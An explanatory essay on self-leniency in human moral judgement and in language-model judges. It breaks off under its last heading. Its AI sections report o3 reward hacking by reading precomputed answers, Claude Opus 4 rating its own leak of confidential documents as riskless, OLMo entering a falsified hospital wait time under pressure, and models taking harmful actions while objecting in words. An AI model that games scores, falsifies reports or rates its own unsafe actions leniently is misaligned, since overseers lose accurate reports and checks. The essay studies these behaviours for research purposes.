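# Leniency toward one's own conduct in people and in language models

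## Four ways to test whether a judge is lenient toward itself

Self-leniency means judging an act more favourably because it is one's own. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, mostly in moral matters such as blame and fairness. More recently, researchers have found something that looks similar in language models (the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude). Models often score their own answers above those of other models, and sometimes rate an action as safer when it appears to be their own.

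*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes a laboratory task that provides a human example. Experimenters randomly assign one participant to be the Decider and another to be the Receiver. The Decider chooses between less money with fewer painful electric shocks for the Receiver and more money with more shocks. In a companion task, participants rate how blameworthy someone else's choices of this kind were. Suppose a Decider takes the extra money, then rates her own choice and a stranger's choice with the same sums and shocks. If she blames the stranger more, she is being lenient toward herself.

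*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, handled email for a simulated company and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. When the researchers showed it such a disclosure in a fresh conversation, it sometimes rated the risk at 9 or 10 out of 10. It rated the same disclosure 0 when they asked in a follow-up question, in a conversation where the forwarding already appeared as its own step.

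The likeness may be superficial, because the Decider has money at stake and perhaps a reputation to protect, while the model has neither in any obvious sense.

### Knowing and doing

Leniency matters most when people knowingly act against their own standards, or when a model knowingly acts against what its users and developers want. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives a clear example. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast piece of code. Instead of doing the computation, o3 wrote a program that looked up the answer the scoring software had already worked out. METR then asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

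On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably judged that its cheating was in line with what users wanted. It may have misunderstood these tasks, in which case clearer instructions might help. Or it may have understood them and been lenient toward itself, in which case its answers to the question that exposed the problem in the first example hide the problem here. The answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A first step would be to present the same code to o3 as somebody else's work and ask the same question.

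Researchers call the difference between what an actor can correctly say and what the actor does the knowing–doing gap. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a repeated game in which two players do best by taking turns at getting their way. GPT-4 could predict the turn-taking pattern when asked, yet kept choosing its own preferred option. The gap in people is an old subject, and psychologists use the term moral disengagement for the ways people reinterpret a harmful act so that their standards no longer condemn it. An honest verdict on one's own act is one of the few things that reveal the gap, so leniency hides it from other people and possibly from the actor too.

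Khullar and colleagues point out that programs that write code may also review it, and that assistants that use tools may decide whether their own next step is safe. A lenient judgment in either case can let through bad code or an unsafe action.

### How a language model acts as a judge

A language-model judge is a language model used to score or compare outputs or actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads a question and one response, writes out its reasoning and gives a score, such as 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, it reads an instruction and two responses and picks the better response (*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, 2025). In reference-guided scoring, it also receives a reference answer to grade against. Developers like the method because it costs far less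 than paying people to read everything, and the earlier studies collected in *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) found substantial agreement between such judges and human preferences.

A test's format limits what it can find about leniency. Pairwise judging compares two different responses, so it can show which author's work a judge favours, but it cannot rate the same response under two different authors' names, as pointwise scoring can.

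A conversation with a language model is one long text divided into user turns, which contain the person's messages, and assistant turns, which contain the model's. Before each reply the model reads the whole text again, and in the simplest set-up it has no other record of what it did earlier. An action in an assistant turn therefore appears to the model as its own, even if nobody mentions who wrote it.

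Experimenters can paste another author's text into an assistant turn, which is called prefilling, or present text the model wrote in a user turn of a new conversation. A careful experiment changes either who wrote the text or where it appears, but not both. A test is on-policy when the model judges text it generated itself, and off-policy when the text comes from elsewhere. Many tests of model judges are off-policy because a fixed set of examples is convenient, but such tests can miss any leniency that depends on the model being the author.

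### The same act under a different author

A reader may see four different comparisons described as evidence of self-bias. They are easy to confuse, but they answer different questions. The first compares how a judge rates its own work with how it rates other people's work. The second keeps the act the same and changes who did it. The third compares the judge's verdict with an outside measure of truth. The fourth compares the standard the judge professes with its actual conduct.

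Keeping the act and changing the author is the most direct test of self-leniency. It has a simple formula:

L(a) = r(a, self) − r(a, other)

Here a is the act and r is the rating the judge gives it, once with the judge as the author and once with somebody else as the author. The meaning of L's sign depends on what r measures. If r measures approval (how correct, how fair, how fit to accept), leniency makes L positive. If r measures risk, harm or blame, a lower rating is more lenient, so leniency makes L negative. In the case of the leaked documents, L is 0 − 9 = −9, or −10 where the outside rating was 10. An L of the opposite sign indicates hypercrisy, which is judging oneself more harshly than others for the same act. Replacing r with 10 − r reverses a 0-to-10 risk scale and changes L into −L, so that a positive L means leniency on both kinds of scale.

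Both ratings have to use the same scale and instructions. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* reports that researchers have rarely varied the scale on its own, so we can't assume that a two-point difference means the same on every scale. A single pair of ratings proves little because judges are noisy, so the test should use the average of L over many acts and repeated ratings.

When that average clearly differs from zero, the content of the acts cannot be the reason, because both ratings are of the same content. But we can't tell from L which of the two ratings is right. A judge who gives her own essay an 8 and the same essay a 5 under a stranger's name may be flattering herself, or she may be suspicious of strangers. A third rating, with no author named, helps to distinguish these. Khullar and colleagues subtract an unlabelled rating like this in their main analysis, so their measure is similar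 to L but not identical.

Changing who performed an action can also change other things that affect the judgment. A person remembers why she acted but doesn't know why a stranger did, and taking known reasons into account is not obviously a bias. For a model, moving an action from an assistant turn to a user turn also changes the layout of the text. Researchers can check whether layout matters by repeating the move with an action that another model wrote. If the difference in judgment stays just as large, the layout is probably responsible.

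The second complication has the opposite effect. If a judge recognises its own work under someone else's name, r(a, other) already includes some leniency, so L is too small.

### Own work against others' work

Most research on self-preference, a model's tendency to score or rank its own outputs above those of others, compares different outputs. Call the judge's own output a and the rival output b. A line of arithmetic shows what such a comparison mixes together:

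r(a, self) − r(b, other) = L(a) + [r(a, other) − r(b, other)]

The bracket is the difference the judge would see between the two outputs if someone else had written both. It can be large for reasons other than leniency. Khullar and colleagues note that a stronger model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and that different developers may build different preferences into their models. Taste can also make the bracket large, since a judge that prefers short answers will tend to write them and then favor them when judging. So a judge can show strong self-preference even when L is exactly zero.

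Someone who lets a model rank its competitors only needs to know whether the ranking favors the model's own output more than quality explains. They don't need to separate taste from leniency, because both distort the ranking. But someone who asks whether authorship changes the verdict does need to separate the two.

### A verdict against the facts

Neither comparison so far can say that a lenient verdict is wrong. For that one needs an outside measure, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Write t(a) for the score an act deserves:

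r(a, self) − t(a) = L(a) + [r(a, other) − t(a)]

This time the bracket stands for the judge's general tendency to overrate everyone. A model that misses half of its own errors may also miss half of the errors in other people's and models' work.

*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) has an example of how comparing a model's self-assessment with an outside judge's can mislead. Twelve models marked which of their own inferences about a user went too far, and an outside judge marked the same inferences. Qwen3-8B reported the lowest rate of overreach, 13.0%, but the outside judge gave it the highest, 48.7%. The gap could reflect leniency toward itself, but the paper also offers the plausible explanation that some models label nearly everything as reasonable while others are strict. To tell which is right, one would need the models' labels for each other's inferences.

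In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pushback, and how often capable AI agents in general would. They also measured the models' actual behaviour. For harmful behaviours, the models' predictions about themselves were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than their predictions about agents in general. The models also predicted lower rates for themselves than were measured, so better behaviour does not simply explain the difference. Because the models predicted rates rather than judged particular acts, the study at best measures something close to L.

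In moral questions there is often no agreed t(a) at all, and this comparison is then unavailable.

### A professed standard against an act

The last test compares what actors say is right with what they do. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) presents scenarios built for this comparison. In one, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency wait is thirty-eight minutes, and a bonus that funds her job depends on reporting less than thirty. The model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently chose the true figure when asked in the third person what Dana should enter, but it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 attempts when placed in her position.

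A gap like this shows that the model's conduct does not match its standard, but it is not evidence of leniency, because nobody asked the model to rate what it had done. A model can have such a gap without being lenient, as o3 did when it cheated and then condemned the cheating every time.

The comparison also needs controls. Reblitz-Richardson found that rewording changed the model's stated judgment in 30% of scenarios, so some apparent contradictions between its judgments and actions reflect only inconsistent judgment. The model also reasoned before judging but acted immediately. He therefore paired every scenario with a version without the bonus or other pressure, and counted only how much larger the gap between judgment and action was under pressure.

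Other papers measure the gap differently. *Lumen-bench* (2026) looked at 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call, and in 8.57% of them the model took a harmful action while refusing or raising an ethical objection in words. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used a classifier trained on a model's internal activity. The classifier separated dangerous medical cases from harmless ones almost perfectly (98.2% on a measure where 50% is chance), but the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the dangers. These two percentages measure different things, and information researchers can extract from inside a model is weaker evidence that the model "knows" something than a verdict it states itself.

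The word hypocrisy covers two of the four comparisons, which causes confusion. Yu and colleagues distinguish between a hypocrite who judges a decision to be wrong but makes it anyway and one who judges another person more harshly than himself for doing the same thing. A smoker who preaches against smoking and blames herself for every cigarette is a hypocrite only in the first sense. A driver who forgives his own late braking but curses everyone else's is a hypocrite in the second sense, even if he never professed any rule about braking. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports "hypocrisy" rates in models between 4% and 79%, depending on the subject, but it uses the word for models that identified a harm as wrong and then assisted with it, so those rates carry no information about L.

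### What would make the bias structural

If L shows leniency in some experiment, the cause may have little to do with authorship itself. Yu and colleagues offer one such explanation for the shock task. People blame a harmful choice less when it brings a large profit, and they value their own profits more than other people's, so they blame themselves less than a stranger for the same profitable choice. On this account, the leniency should be weaker in generous people and presumably vanish when the choice brings no profit.

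A structural bias, by contrast, comes from the judge also being the author, so it recurs across tasks and persists when the judge tries to be accurate. Evidence for it would be an L that shows leniency on unrelated tasks, including tasks where the judge gains nothing, even when the judge is paid for accuracy, given time to think or simply asked to be fair. The leniency would also have to disappear when someone else with the same information, tastes and interests judges instead. If a Decider's friend, who shares the money, excuses the choice just as readily, the leniency comes from interest rather than authorship.

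The claim that authorship produces leniency would be weakened if L stayed near zero, changed sign from task to task, or disappeared when the judge was simply asked to be careful. It would also be weakened if, of two judges in the same position, only one was lenient. Reblitz-Richardson found this kind of difference for the knowing–doing gap. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each trained a model further from the same Llama-3.1 starting point, and only Meta's showed the gap. If leniency varied in the same way, being the author would not be enough to produce it.

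If a model's leniency disappears once its action is moved to a new conversation with no sign of who wrote it, we would expect this result from a structural bias, because the remedy works by hiding who the author is. To count as evidence against such a bias, a remedy would have to make the verdict accurate while the judge remained fully aware that the action was its own.

A study that finds no leniency also needs to show that its method could have detected it. Reblitz-Richardson's study also tested every model with instructions that ordered the wrong action, to establish how large a gap the method could detect. A study of leniency could similarly include a condition that asks the judge outright to favour its own work. Without a comparable check, a null result is weak evidence about structure.

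## How people excuse their own wrongdoing

*Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), by the Stanford University psychologist Albert Bandura, gives the best-known psychological account of how people can sincerely hold a standard, break it and feel fine. Bandura thought that theories of morality had paid too much attention to how people reason about right and wrong and too little to what they do.

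### Standards and self-sanctions

According to Bandura, young children behave well mainly because other people set and enforce rules. As they grow up, they adopt their own standards and enforce them themselves. They watch what they do, judge it against their standards and the circumstances, and react with self-respect or self-condemnation, which Bandura calls self-sanctions. These mostly work in advance, since a person who expects to despise herself for lying will usually avoid lying.

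But self-sanctions only start when a person sees that a standard applies to what she is doing. Suppose Ruth, a sales manager, adds a $60 private dinner to her expense claim for a business trip. She believes stealing is wrong and would be ashamed if she thought of the claim as stealing. Through moral disengagement, she can find another way to think about the claim, which lets her take the money and still believe stealing is wrong. Her standard doesn't change, so she may still be scrupulous about everything else.

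Bandura groups eight mechanisms of moral disengagement by whether they change how a person sees the act, their own part in it, the harm, or the victim. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) groups them in much the same way.

### Eight excuses for one expense claim

Three of the mechanisms change how Ruth sees the act. In moral justification, she gives it a worthy purpose by telling herself that she has worked unpaid weekends and is owed something in return. In euphemistic labelling, she calls it "rounding up". In advantageous comparison, she compares it with what the director did when he billed the company for a family holiday. Bandura considers these three together the most powerful because they can replace self-blame with self-approval, so that Ruth may even feel she has done something just.

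Two more excuses obscure her own role. In displacement of responsibility, she recalls that her boss told everyone to claim whatever the system accepts, and concludes that the decision was his. In diffusion of responsibility, she thinks that the whole department pads its claims and that two other people sign hers.

She can also ignore or distort the consequences. She tells herself that a company that size will never notice sixty dollars, and she avoids asking whose budget it comes from.

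The last two concern the victim. In dehumanization, Ruth thinks of the company as a machine with no people in it who could lose anything. In attribution of blame, she decides the company brought this on itself by setting a stingy meal allowance.

*Always the hero to ourselves* (Moore, 2016) describes one of Moore's MBA students, who wrote in an essay that he would never steal and confessed in the next paragraph that he took a newspaper from Starbucks every day without paying. When Moore pointed out the contradiction, he replied that it wasn't theft, because he wouldn't steal. He said that he was getting even with a greedy corporation, that the cost to it was "minute and irrelevant", and that the habit was a new purchasing policy. Moore detected no insincerity.

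Most of Bandura's own evidence concerns much more serious conduct. In a 1975 experiment, he and two colleagues let participants punish groups of problem solvers with electric shocks, which nobody actually received. Participants decided on the punishment either alone or as a team, and the experimenters described the problem solvers in humanizing, neutral or animal-like terms. Participants punished more severely when they shared the responsibility or had heard the dehumanizing description, and much more severely still when both applied. Those in the combined condition often justified the punishment, while those who acted alone toward humanized people rarely did.

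The experimenters controlled the circumstances, so we can be fairly confident that the circumstances caused the extra severity. We can be less confident that the excuses did, because the experiment didn't vary them separately, and people who have just been cruel have a reason to look for excuses.

### Older excuses, and a missing one

In 1957, before Bandura drew up his list, the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described five "techniques of neutralization" that young offenders use. They concluded that delinquents share the ordinary moral code and find ways to suspend it, since delinquents often feel guilty and often admire honest people. They were arguing against the view that delinquents have their own moral code, which approves of crime.

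Four of the five techniques closely resemble items in Bandura's list. Denial of responsibility resembles displacement, denial of injury resembles the distortion of consequences, denial of the victim ("they had it coming") resembles the attribution of blame, and the appeal to higher loyalties resembles moral justification. The fifth, condemnation of the condemners, has no clear counterpart. Ruth would be using it if she answered the auditor's questions by saying that auditors cheat on their own expenses.

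So the eight mechanisms are probably not a complete inventory. *The role of propensity to moral disengagement in the prediction of non-ethics* (Ramos-Villagrasa, Fernández-del-Río and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a simpler scheme from Schaefer and Bouwmeester. An excuse can make the behaviour seem not wrong, the actor seem not responsible, or both.

These excuses show self-leniency only if people accept them more readily for themselves than for others. If Ruth would excuse an identical claim from her colleague Tom because everybody pads their expenses, L is zero. Bandura's theory explains how people avoid condemning themselves, but they could do that while excusing everyone else too.

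### Before the act or after it

Bandura claims that people do not ordinarily do harm until they have justified it to themselves, and that this justification makes the act possible. Alternatively, people may act for ordinary reasons, such as money or convenience, and find an excuse later to cope with what they did. The criminologist Travis Hirschi raised this possibility about the techniques of neutralization, and it applies equally to Bandura's mechanisms.

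There is experimental evidence for both orders. Moore describes a 1958 study in which the psychologist Judson Mills asked schoolchildren for their views on cheating and then gave them a chance to cheat. The children who cheated became substantially more lenient about cheating afterwards, especially if they had done it for a small reward. The theory of cognitive dissonance predicts this effect of the small reward. The children chose whether to cheat, so the cheaters may have differed from the others from the start, but their views changed after the act.

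Moore also describes an experiment by Shalvi and colleagues (2011) that supports the opposite order, in which the excuse comes before the wrongdoing. Participants rolled a die and received a dollar for each point they reported. Some rolled once, and others rolled several times but were told to report only the first roll. Those who rolled several times lied more, particularly when one of the later rolls was high. Reporting a six plausibly feels less like lying if you really did roll one, and the extra rolls gave participants material for that excuse before anyone had lied.

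When a person repeats similar acts, the distinction between excusing an act beforehand and excusing it afterward blurs, because an excuse found after one act is available before the next. If Ruth consoles herself in March by thinking that everybody does it, she will have that excuse ready in April. Bandura quotes a prison guard who strapped prisoners' legs to the chair in the gas chamber at executions. The guard said that he wasn't the executioner, and that at first he would think about it after he got home, but after 126 executions it was "just another job".

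If people mostly make excuses after acting, studies that ask them to imagine their own wrongdoing will miss much of their leniency toward themselves, because participants have nothing to excuse yet.

### Process or trait

Bandura describes moral disengagement as a process by which a person excuses a particular act. He argues that people with the same standards behave differently in different circumstances because some circumstances make it easier to disengage. Many later researchers have instead treated disengagement as a stable trait that is stronger in some people than in others.

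Ramos-Villagrasa and colleagues studied the trait by asking 405 employees to rate their agreement with eight general statements on a scale from 1 to 7. They also cite Schaefer and Bouwmeester's complaint that researchers have neglected the distinction between the process and the trait, which makes it hard to tell which one a published result concerns. A high score on such a questionnaire would show that Ruth finds excuses of this sort persuasive in general, but not whether she used one for the dinner. To find that out, researchers would have to ask about the claim itself, preferably more than once, or compare people who have an excuse available with people who don't, as Shalvi and colleagues did.

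Self-leniency is more likely to be structural if nearly everyone excuses their own wrongdoing when it threatens their self-respect than if the tendency is a trait that some people have much more of than others. Even if nearly everyone does it, the cause might be the threat, and authorship would matter only because people's own acts are the ones that threaten their self-respect.

### What the correlations can show

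Many studies have measured moral disengagement by questionnaire and found that it is associated with misconduct. Luo and Bussey (2023), in *Moral disengagement in youth*, combined 157 studies with a total of 118,501 participants and found a significant association between disengagement and transgressive behaviour. They also examined 35 correlates of disengagement, including empathy, parental monitoring and rejection by peers.

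Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, pooled studies of moral disengagement at work. Employees who are more morally disengaged commit more misconduct, do less voluntary work for the organisation, perform their own tasks worse and are more inclined to quit. Bad bosses seem to matter more than good ones, since abusive supervision was strongly linked to more disengagement, but ethical leadership was only weakly linked to less.

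With samples this large, even a weak association is statistically significant, so significance doesn't show how much of the misconduct is accounted for by disengagement. An association of any size also leaves open whether Ruth pads her claims because she has excuses for it or acquired the excuses over years of padding them. Questionnaires filled in on a single afternoon would produce the same correlation either way.

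A third factor might also cause both the excuses and the misconduct. In the sample that Ramos-Villagrasa and colleagues studied, the tendency to disengage correlated at 0.40 with each of Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism (1 would be a perfect correlation). Callous and manipulative people might do more harm with or without excuses. Ogunfowora and colleagues partly address this concern, because disengagement still helped to predict misconduct after they controlled for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. But controlling for these traits doesn't account for the effect of an abusive boss, who might drive employees both to misbehave and to feel justified.

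Ogunfowora and colleagues also found that disengagement is linked to misconduct partly through lower moral awareness, more permissive judgment and less anticipated guilt. This is the route Bandura described. But this kind of analysis normally assumes which variable comes first, so it can't settle the dispute over which one does. Better evidence would come from measuring people's excuses before they have a chance to misbehave, controlling for their past misconduct, and then observing what they do.

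### Guilt afterwards

People who readily excuse their own wrongdoing seem to expect less guilt before they act, which fits the idea that excuses prevent self-condemnation. After the act, however, Ogunfowora and colleagues found that people higher in moral disengagement, the tendency to make such excuses, reported more guilt and shame about their misconduct. *Do moral disengagers experience guilt following workplace misconduct* reports the same pattern from three studies, which covered mistreatment of other people, unethical conduct at work, and objectively measured cheating. Moral disengagement was also indirectly linked to emotional exhaustion.

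Bandura's theory could still be right despite this apparent counterevidence. People who readily disengage commit more misconduct, so they have more to feel guilty about. Each excuse might reduce guilt about the act it excuses, even as the person's total guilt rises. Testing this would require comparing people who had done the same thing and differed only in whether they had excused it.

The finding does count against the idea that excuses make guilt disappear. Ruth's thoughts about the meal allowance may ease her guilt while she fills in the form but not a week later. That would mean she still held to her standard, as Sykes and Matza supposed people do. Or guilt may come first and lead people to look for excuses, in which case the people who feel guiltiest would have the most excuses. Either way, people may judge themselves leniently when they act and more harshly later, so studies that ask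 only once can overstate how lenient people are.

### Cheating within limits

In 2008, Mazar, Amir and Ariely proposed a related theory, self-concept maintenance, which holds that many people will cheat for profit, but only as much as they can while still thinking well of themselves. On this theory, Ruth adds one dinner and not ten because she can add one and still see herself as honest. The theory is about how much people cheat, whereas Bandura's mechanisms are ways they justify it to themselves.

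In their first experiment, Mazar and colleagues gave participants a set of puzzles, with an opportunity and an incentive to overstate how many they had solved. Beforehand, some participants recalled the Ten Commandments, while others recalled ten books they had read in high school. Among those able to cheat, people who had recalled the Commandments reported solving 1.45 fewer puzzles than those who had recalled books (about half a standard deviation, d = 0.48). This fitted the theory, because people who have just thought about morality should find it harder to cheat and still feel honest.

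The result did not replicate. In 2018 Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, combined 25 direct replications with 5,786 participants, all following one protocol fixed in advance. Their main analysis used 19 of the replications, with 4,674 participants. Among participants who could cheat, those who had recalled the Commandments reported solving 0.11 *more* matrices than those who had recalled books (d = −0.04). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. So if the reminder reduces cheating at all, it probably does so by less than a tenth of a matrix, which is about a sixteenth of the original effect.

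The replications undermine the claim that reminding people of moral standards makes them cheat less, at least when the reminder is a list of commandments. They did not test whether people hold back from cheating to protect their self-image, or whether people reinterpret their cheating so that it seems honest, so they don't contradict those ideas, though they do remove a well-known piece of support for them.

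Moral disengagement might explain why the reminder failed. Ruth can sincerely recite the commandment against stealing and still file her claim, because she doesn't see the claim as stealing. Moore's student knew that theft was wrong and had just written so. If people usually accept the standard but don't think it covers what they are doing, a reminder would need to address whether it does. This explanation is a guess made after the fact, and the replications offer no evidence for it.

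### Sharing the blame with an AI

Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, tested displacement of responsibility when a person and an AI system both contribute to a harm, using three studies with 1,259 participants in total. The AI served only as a possible excuse. Participants judged the people involved on a scale from −50 (very bad, a lot of blame) to 50 (very good, a lot of praise).

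In the first study, 391 people imagined that either they or someone called Alex had put a self-driving Tesla into its "Assertive" mode, and that the car had then hit a pedestrian. The average approval rating was −32.6 for oneself and −36.0 for Alex, so L is 3.4, a small amount of leniency. Different participants rated the two drivers, so L here compares group averages. People also attributed somewhat more agency to the car when they imagined themselves as its owner (3.9 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale). Dong and Bocian treat perceived agency as a stand-in for responsibility, which is debatable because one of the questions asked how well the car could feel what was happening around it, and a car that perceives more is not obviously more to blame.

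The second study, with 587 people, is more informative. Participants imagined a scenario in which either they or a person called Riley had ten dollars to divide with a stranger, consulted an AI moral adviser called Delphi, and then kept eight dollars. Delphi had called this split ethical in one version and unethical in the other.

| Delphi's verdict on keeping $8 | Rating of oneself | Rating of Riley | L |
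|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 | 9.2 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 | −5.3 |

People were lenient toward themselves when the AI had approved, but when it had objected they judged themselves more harshly than they judged Riley, a pattern called hypercrisy. The act and its author were the same in both versions, so authorship alone cannot explain the leniency.

Dong and Bocian conclude that people go easier on themselves when they can pass some of the responsibility to the AI. But if Delphi's approval had simply left Riley fully responsible, Riley's rating should have stayed about the same. Instead it fell by 7.9 points, more than the 6.6 points by which people's ratings of themselves rose. Perhaps participants suspected Riley of consulting Delphi to get permission, and assumed that they themselves would have asked in good faith. If so, much of the gap between the two ratings comes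 from suspicion of strangers.

The third study adds little about how people judge themselves, because its 281 participants judged only other people, of their own or the other gender. They judged their own gender more leniently when Delphi had approved the selfish split (−0.5 against −7.6), but not when no AI was involved (−9.9 against −8.6). The paper reports a significant test result for the smaller difference and a non-significant one for the larger, so it probably swapped the two results.

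The studies have other limitations. In the first two, the main tests appear to treat each participant's four ratings as if they came from four different people, which would make the results look more certain than they are. All the wrongdoing was imaginary, so participants didn't have to live with a real act and had no real money to keep. No version included a human adviser who approved the split, so people might shift blame in the same way onto any adviser who told them to go ahead.

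## Do people judge their own acts more gently than other people's?

To test whether people accept an excuse more readily for themselves than for someone else, researchers need a selfish act that ordinary participants will commit and that other participants can watch. Most have asked a participant to divide a pleasant job and a tedious one between herself and a stranger.

### Batson's coin

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues introduced the task in the 1990s to study people who want to look moral without giving anything up. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* (Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange, 2019) describes a typical version. A participant could take the good job, which came with raffle tickets, give it to an anonymous partner, or flip a coin. About half chose the coin. A fair coin would have given them the good job half the time, but about 90% ended up with it. They still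 felt morally superior to the people who had taken it without flipping.

Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange ran three online versions with 1,151 people in total. In one, 242 participants chose to flip a coin of their own, and 168 (69%) then took the shorter task. With fair coins, about 121 should have got the longer task, but only 74 accepted it. So nearly four in ten of those who should have got the longer task seem to have ignored the result or never flipped the coin.

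Batson's participants were hypocrites in that they broke a standard they professed. His task doesn't measure L, because nobody rates the same choice made by someone else. A person who cheats on a coin toss may judge a stranger who does the same just as leniently.

### Rating a selfish choice

Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno, psychologists at Northeastern University, added the missing ratings in 2007. Participants could assign two jobs as they liked or use a random procedure. According to Jones (2011), a science blogger, one job was a short survey and a photo game that took ten minutes, and the other was 45 minutes of logic puzzles and mental rotation. About 88% gave themselves the easy job without using the random procedure (Northeastern University, 2007). Some participants then rated how fairly they had acted, and others rated someone else who had made the same choice. Jones reports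 that, on a 7-point scale, people rated their own choices 4 on average and a stranger's 3, so L was about 1.

Valdesolo and DeSteno also told some raters that the other person shared a trivial trait with them, a tendency to overestimate how often things happen. These raters judged that person at least as leniently as people judged themselves. Raters who believed the person belonged to the opposite group judged him more harshly than raters who knew nothing about him.

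According to *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, a journalist's account, the same researchers ran a similar experiment in 2008 with 94 participants, 87 of whom (93%) took the easy job. The average fairness rating was 4.5 for a person's own selfish choice and 3.1 for someone else's, so L is 1.4.

The accounts disagree about who rated whom. In the journalist's version, the same people rated themselves and then another person, and everyone who had chosen selfishly judged themselves more gently. Northeastern University (2008) and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Working to Ignore Our Vice* (2008), describe separate groups for the two ratings. Separate groups are more likely, because the university is closer to the research. If so, 1.4 is the difference between two group averages, and it can't show how many individuals had a double standard.

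Using separate groups also makes the ratings hard to interpret, because the people who watched someone else take the easy job had never faced the choice. Many of them probably assumed they would have used the random procedure, although almost none of those who faced the choice did. Their harsher ratings may therefore come from never having felt the temptation. Researchers could check this by letting the watchers divide the jobs first.

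A related worry matters less. The people rating themselves had all chosen selfishly, whereas the watchers presumably included a few who would have been fair and might be stricter. But if 7% of the watchers were like this and all gave the lowest possible rating, the rest would still have averaged about 3.3, leaving a gap of 1.2.

### Does leniency take effort?

Valdesolo and DeSteno asked some of the choosers in the 2008 experiment to rate their own fairness while remembering a string of seven digits. These participants showed no leniency toward themselves, rating their own choice as no fairer than other people rated a stranger's. Jones notes that remembering the digits made people tougher on themselves, not easier on others.

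Schwitzgebel compares two explanations of leniency. People may automatically see whatever they do as acceptable and look for reasons afterwards, or they may first see their own act as they would anybody's and then have to work to excuse it. If leniency were automatic, it should persist while people are remembering digits. It vanished, so Schwitzgebel favours the second explanation, and DeSteno draws the same conclusion.

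If this explanation is right, telling people to think harder about whether they acted fairly could backfire, because thinking is how they find the excuse. The bias would persist even when people had time to think, as a structural bias should. But the digit result suggests that judging one's own act isn't enough to produce leniency, because distracted people were not lenient toward themselves.

Later evidence on intuitive judgment is mixed. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, noticed that researchers in earlier studies found less hypocrisy when they loaded people's memory or hurried them, but more when they tired out people's self-control. All three methods are supposed to make people rely on intuition.

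Sun and colleagues therefore compared the two methods in one experiment with 150 students, who rated how acceptable various transgressions were when they or someone else committed them. One group memorised a jumble of characters such as "f594jn8", and a control group memorised seven identical characters. A third group did a Stroop task, naming the colour of a word's letters while ignoring its meaning (for example, the word "red" in blue letters). The control group rated their own transgressions 0.50 points more acceptable than other people's. The difference was 0.03 in the group that memorised the jumble and 1.01 in the group that did the Stroop task.

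According to Sun and colleagues, a memory load leaves people without the mental capacity to make excuses, while the Stroop task weakens the self-control that normally restrains hypocrisy. This makes it harder to say what people do by default. In Valdesolo and DeSteno's account, people first react impartially and then work to soften that reaction. But if tired people favour themselves more, impartiality seems to take effort too.

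There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The differences from the control group are about one and a half standard deviations in each direction, several times the effect that Sun and colleagues chose their sample size to detect. Participants with the memory load said that it hardly interfered with their reading (2.9 on a 7-point scale, against 2.1 in the control group), so it would be surprising if it removed a double standard entirely. In a further study, the memory load made participants more lenient when they were in a bad mood.

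### The replication

Valdesolo and DeSteno's 2007 experiment had 76 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*. Each participant rated either themselves, a stranger, someone from their own group or someone from the other group. If the participants were split evenly, each average comes from 19 people.

Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel repeated the experiment online with 610 Americans and reported the results in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (2024). They registered their plan in advance, which left them less free to pick a flattering analysis later. Participants estimated how many dots were on a screen, and the researchers then randomly labelled them "overestimators" or "underestimators". After an online chat in groups of four, either the participant or another person assigned two jobs, an easy eight-minute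 image test and twenty minutes of difficult logic problems.

Robertson and her colleagues did not reproduce the 2007 results. They excluded the altruists who had taken the hard job themselves. The remaining participants generally rated their own conduct, that of members of their own group and that of members of the other group as equally fair, so L was close to zero. Only people who identified strongly with their made-up group favoured it.

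In a second experiment, with 606 participants, Robertson and her colleagues replaced the made-up groups with Democrats and Republicans. Participants rated the choices of people from the opposing party as less fair than those of people from their own, although the jobs had nothing to do with politics. The researchers attribute this to hostility toward the opposing party rather than special warmth toward one's own. The same could happen in a test of self-leniency. If the rater dislikes the other person, L will look like leniency even when she rates herself as she would a neutral stranger.

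The replication may have been too mild. Its hard job took 12 minutes longer than the easy one, compared with 35 minutes in the original, so participants may have felt that there was little to excuse. The original's main gap was also between oneself and a stranger of unknown group, but this is a weak defense of the original because in 2007 people judged the opposite group even more harshly than a stranger. If the original pattern were robust, the gap between oneself and the opposite group should have been the easiest to find.

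FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records no other attempt to replicate the 2007 study.

### Easier on friends than on oneself

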